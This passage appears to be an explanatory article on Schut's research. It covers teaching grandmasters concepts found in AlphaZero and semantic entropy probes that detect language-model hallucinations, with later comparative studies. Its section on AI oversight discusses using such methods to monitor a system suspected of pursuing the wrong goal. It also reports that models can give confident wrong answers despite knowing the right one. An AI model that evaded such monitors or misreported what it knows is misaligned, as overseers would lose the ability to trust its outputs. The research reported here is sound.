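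In one puzzle, White's strongest pieces are close to Black's king, and most players would continue the attack. The grandmaster captured on that side, which gave White only an equal position. AlphaZero withdrew its queen and regrouped on the far side of the board, and this slow plan was the only way to keep an advantage.

Some differences come from AlphaZero's training objective. It trained against itself, so its move choices assume an equally strong opponent, while people play opponents who get tired and make mistakes. In a drawn queen endgame, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced the draw immediately. The grandmaster objected that other moves also drew and gave White chances to go wrong, adding, "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play". AlphaZero's training rewards neither creating such chances nor winning quickly.

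Others come from computing power. In another puzzle, AlphaZero kept the queens on the board despite an attack on its king, because it had calculated a tactical defence. The grandmaster said the threat would have been worrying, and Schut accepts that such moves are riskier for people. She argues that AlphaZero may still use its extra calculation to find ideas that people can learn.

Not everything in M−H is worth teaching. A player who copied AlphaZero in the queen endgame would score a point in the experiment but would give up a chance to win in a real game. The slow regrouping is more promising to teach, because a person can learn to look at the other side of the board without matching AlphaZero's calculation.

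### How Schut would improve the teaching

Schut considers the study's method, in which players read fixed lines of analysis, a simple starting point. She would let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A player who wondered why the natural bishop move was inferior could then test it, even if the fixed lines didn't cover the relevant variation. This could also show whether the player had missed an idea or a calculation, which would address the blogger's objection.

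She extends the argument to other fields. Most explanations of a model's output come in one step, with no chance to ask for clarification. In her medical example, a doctor points out that a model has ignored a feature that clinicians consider essential, and the model revises its reasoning or its prediction. This exchange could correct real errors, but if the model was right to ignore the feature, the correction could replace a discovery with what people already believe. An outside check, such as patient outcomes, would have to settle the disagreement.

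Schut also proposes using models of human learners, based on cognitive science, to predict which concepts people could learn. She acknowledges that teaching a weaker version of AlphaZero may differ from teaching a person. A single lesson is unlikely to suit everyone, because people have different prior knowledge and may understand the same concept differently.

She also worries that linking a new concept to old ones, as the graph does, may lead people to see every discovery as a combination of things they already know. Teaching by example avoids this, but the players had to find the idea the examples shared themselves, and it is still unclear whether they found the one the vector represents.

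The grandmasters had a fixed number of hours, and Schut expects that more time would also help. Her thesis lists unfinished work with Griffiths and others on what helps people learn in online chess. The title of that work mentions time spent thinking and diversity of experience.

Learning from machines can also change which skills people need. Chess players now memorise ideas that programs have found, and they know their opponents do the same. They may therefore choose positions that programs misjudge or that are hard to play without preparation. During the game, players have to guess whether their opponent is still following prepared moves, and Schut notes that they may even use body language and the clock to mislead each other about this. She expects similar changes in other fields as AI takes over some tasks and makes others more important.

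### Could the method help people oversee AI?

Some readers saw a use for the study in AI safety. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, groups it with research on contrast pairs (inputs that differ in one chosen respect). In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used such pairs to find directions in a language model's hidden states that correlate with truth, without telling the model which statements were true.

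The post connects this work to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to extract what a model has learned when people cannot check the answer themselves. It cites Burns's argument that methods without human labels should keep working on superhuman systems. The AlphaZero study offers some support, because its labels came from AlphaZero's own search and the four grandmasters, whom AlphaZero could easily beat, predicted its choices better after an hour of study.

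But predicting a system's choices is only part of overseeing it. The team could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct because chess games have clear results and AlphaZero wins them. An overseer who suspects that a system is pursuing the wrong goal can't assume its choices are correct. The overseer would also need to know that the system relies on the concepts, which the team did not test for the 13 they taught.

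An overseer may also have to look in a system's later layers for the reasons behind its best moves. In the chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied, the later layers drove the stronger play but matched human concepts least.

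## How semantic entropy probes detect hallucinations

Schut also contributed to a method for detecting a language model's hallucinations, which are plausible-sounding but false and arbitrary statements. For example, a model is hallucinating if it names a different birthplace for an obscure poet each time someone asks. Like the AlphaZero study, the method takes its labels from a model's own behaviour instead of from people.

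In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how much a model's answers to a question would vary, without generating those answers. Schut is the fourth of six authors. Jannik Kossen conceived the project and wrote the paper, and Jiatong Han wrote the code and ran all the experiments. Schut joined a hackathon where four of the authors refined the idea and got the first positive results. She also contributed expertise on interpretability and suggested extensive improvements to the writing. Kossen and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. No chapter of Schut's thesis builds on it, and it is much less her own project than the AlphaZero study.

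### Measuring how much answers differ

The probes build on semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published a fuller account in *Nature* in 2024. Semantic entropy is based on the idea that a model will keep giving the same answer to a question if it has learned the answer, but will give different answers if it is guessing.

The method groups answers by meaning, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all mean the same thing, and counting them as different answers would overstate the uncertainty. The researchers sample ten answers to the same question, with a setting that lets the model vary its output. A second language model then checks which answers entail which others, and two answers share a group only if each entails the other. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but the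 reverse doesn't hold, so those two answers go into separate groups.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the fraction of the answers in group k. If seven answers name Paris, two name Lyon and one names Marseille, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If all ten answers fall into one group, the entropy is 0. If every answer has a different meaning, it is 2.30, the highest value possible with ten answers.

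The drawback of semantic entropy is the amount of computation it requires. To judge one answer, the method typically generates five to ten more, so each question takes roughly five to ten times as much computation. Grouping the answers adds to this.

### From ten answers to one hidden state

A semantic entropy probe (SEP) needs repeated sampling only for its training. For each training question, Kossen and colleagues had the model write one answer, choosing the most probable word at each step, and saved a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy.

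They next divided the questions into high and low entropy, using the threshold that minimizes the sum of squared distances between the values and the average on their side. Suppose four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.8 and 2.1. A threshold between 0.3 and 1.8 gives averages of 0.15 and 1.95 and a sum of 0.09. A threshold between 0 and 0.3 gives a sum of 1.86, so the first threshold is better.

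The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state into a probability that the semantic entropy is high. Training can use any set of questions because it doesn't require the correct answers.

The team tried reading the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and at the end of the answer. The first option would let a system decline to answer with almost no computation. For their summary comparisons, they joined the hidden states from five neighbouring layers.

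Training the probe for short answers used 2,000 questions, which means 20,000 sampled answers, but it only has to be done once. Afterwards the probe only does a little arithmetic on numbers the model has already computed. It needs access to those numbers, whereas the version of semantic entropy the team used needs only the text of the answers.

### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

The team tested five open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, asked without the passages), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ Open (questions people typed into Google).

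The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Suppose a detector scores two hallucinations 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucination scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Semantic entropy probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model generated an answer. That state therefore contains information about how much the model's answers will vary.

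Some of the highest scores came from Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, where even probes on early layers scored very high. Kossen and colleagues think the probe was probably just recognising yes-no questions, which are common in BioASQ but not in the other three datasets. A yes-no question has few possible answers, so its entropy is usually low. A model that answers "yes" five times and "no" five times has an entropy of only 0.69, which is lower than in the Paris example, where seven of the ten answers agreed. If the same threshold is used for every question, pure guessing on a yes-no question can therefore be classified as confidence.

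To check that SEPs respond to uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe was not trained on questions with passages, yet its predicted probability of high entropy also fell from its usual level of around 0.9. This is good evidence, though adding a passage also changes the length and form of the prompt. Irrelevant passages would have been a useful control, since they should leave the model uncertain. The starting accuracy of 26% is odd, because they elsewhere report 64.8% for the same model giving short answers to TriviaQA questions. They don't explain the gap, which may come from different prompts.

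SEPs predict entropy in order to find wrong answers. Their main competitor is the accuracy probe, a linear probe trained on labels for whether the model's answers were correct. On questions from the dataset used for training, neither kind was consistently better. The SEPs' average difference from the accuracy probes ranged from −2.0 to +2.8 AUROC points (hundredths), which is respectable for a method trained without correctness labels.

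The SEPs did better on unfamiliar data. For this comparison, the team trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others:

| Model | Answers | SEPs' lead over accuracy probes, in AUROC points (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | full sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |
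| Llama-2-70B | full sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |

The lead was smaller for full-sentence answers, which are closer to how people use chatbots. All four datasets consist of factual questions, so the test doesn't cover transfer to other kinds of tasks, such as summarising or programming. Methods that sample ten answers, including semantic entropy itself, still detected hallucinations better than either probe.

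### Is uncertainty easier to read than truth?

Kossen and colleagues suggest that SEPs transfer better because uncertainty is internal to the model. Semantic entropy depends only on what the model would answer, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Correctness labels can also be wrong. For short answers, the team measured word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong.

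The paper's evidence is that probes predicted semantic entropy considerably better than they predicted correctness, with each probe tested on the kind of questions it had trained on. But entropy can be easy to predict from the form of the question, as it was on BioASQ, so a high score doesn't establish that the probe has found an internal sense of uncertainty, or that what it found will apply to other questions.

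The team's other explanation is that accuracy probes learn shortcuts. For example, if a model does well on geography and badly on medicine, a probe can score well by recognising the topic, but this won't help on a dataset with different topics. That is plausible, but an SEP could learn the same shortcut, because the model's answers probably vary more on topics it knows less about.

*Semantic Entropy Neurons* (Han, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up without Schut, supports part of the argument. The researchers trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that a very small set of neurons predicted semantic entropy as well as the full hidden state did. They then altered those neurons, which is the verification step Schut asks for, and the semantic entropy of the model's answers changed.

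Correctness may be just as internal to a model as uncertainty. Teplica and colleagues (2024), in *SCIURus*, disabled parts of eight models and swapped activations between runs to see which parts affected uncertainty and factual accuracy. On five datasets, uncertainty arose in the same parts that were responsible for accuracy. One might still be easier to read with a probe than the other, but these results don't suggest that models handle them separately.

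### Errors that a model repeats

If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in ten out of ten answers, the answers all fall into one group, the semantic entropy is 0, and the method rates the answer as safe. More samples wouldn't help, and a more accurate SEP would only match the wrong rating more closely. Kossen and colleagues define hallucinations as arbitrary, so a consistent error arguably falls outside what they aim to detect, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

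Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it knows the right one. They chose questions that versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 had answered correctly in repeated trials, then added text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. Some answers were now wrong, and in 10% to 40% of those cases the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy.

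These percentages don't measure how common confident errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to cause mistakes. They also exclude one kind of confident error, cases in which the model had learned a falsehood. But the errors were not just noise. When Simhi and colleagues used semantic entropy to find Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA, the errors from two different prompts overlapped by about 17%, compared with 3% for random sets of errors. *HACK* (2025) also found that Mistral models made even more errors with low semantic entropy when sampling was less random.

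Accuracy probes may have an advantage on confident errors, because their training labels mark these answers as wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate correct from incorrect answers, while probes trained on correctness succeeded. The link between entropy and correctness was especially weak on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy can also be high when the model isn't hallucinating, because an ambiguous question may have several reasonable answers.

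### Comparisons on newer models

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared the methods on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral. Both kinds of probe read the hidden state before the answer. The average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers were:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy, ten samples | SEP | Accuracy probe |
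|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

Each test set had only 150 questions, so the BioASQ result is effectively a tie. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, the accuracy probe scored 0.888 for Qwen3 and the SEP scored 0.779, while for Gemma 3 the two were almost equal. Many of Qwen3's answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of exactly zero. Among these, the accuracy probe often gave the wrong answers a higher risk than the right ones.

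Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend combining an SEP with an accuracy probe. On TriviaQA, the combination did better than either probe alone for all four models. On BioASQ, it never beat the better of the two, so the gain isn't dependable.

They also tested a system that answers only when its estimated risk is low enough. For Ministral on BioASQ, methods based on entropy alone kept the error rate at or below 15% only when the system refused nearly every question. This matters more to someone deploying a model than AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, because many of the answers rated safest can be wrong even when AUROC is good.

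A larger comparison raises doubts about semantic entropy as a training target. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including ones for mathematics, programming and summarising. For question answering, semantic entropy's AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.66 across four Llama and Qwen models. SAPLMA, a classifier that learns from correctness labels and hidden states, scored between 0.74 and 0.81. Collin Burns and colleagues' method for finding truth without labels scored between 0.54 and 0.62.

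Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question instead of ten, which may have worsened semantic entropy's performance. Other researchers have gotten better results with it. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), its AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 across datasets and recent Qwen and Gemma models.

Long answers are harder to check because one answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes. They used web searches to label the training examples. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, they report an AUROC of 0.90 for their probes and 0.71 for semantic entropy, which also requires far more computation.

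*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) trains probes on factuality rather than entropy. Four of the six original SEP authors, Han, Razzak, Kossen and Gal, worked on it with others. Schut was not involved.

### Has the advantage on new tasks held?

Phillips and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, trained and tested their probes on questions from the same dataset. The original study had found no consistent advantage for SEPs in that setting either. SEPs did best on unseen datasets, where they led by 2.2 to 10.5 points. The two groups did not repeat that test, so their results neither confirm nor refute the lead.

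Evidence is mixed on how well probes trained on hallucination labels transfer. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2024), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained such probes on three tasks that required the model to stick to a given source. Each probe did well on the task it was trained for and poorly on the others, which fits the original explanation for the SEPs' advantage.

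In *No Answer Needed* (2025), however, probes trained on correctness labels and given only the question transferred between areas of knowledge, though they failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Obeso and colleagues' probes also detected incorrect answers, although their training labels covered only invented names and similar details. Accuracy probes can evidently learn more than patterns specific to one dataset, and training them on more varied questions might reduce the SEPs' lead.

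SEPs are still a good option when correctness labels are unavailable or expensive. When good labels exist, there is less reason to train on entropy than there seemed to be in 2024, particularly for long answers and for models that repeat the same wrong answer.

Reasoning models add another difficulty because they write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how uncertain such models were about their final answer at each step. The uncertainty stayed high for a while and then dropped abruptly. A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question may therefore flag a problem that the model is about to solve.

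Reading the hidden state a little later may help. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a linear probe trained on correctness needed only a few tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be right. After eight tokens, its AUROC was above 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on the length of the text and the model's uncertainty about the next token. The comparison didn't include semantic entropy, so it doesn't show how well an SEP would do at the same point.
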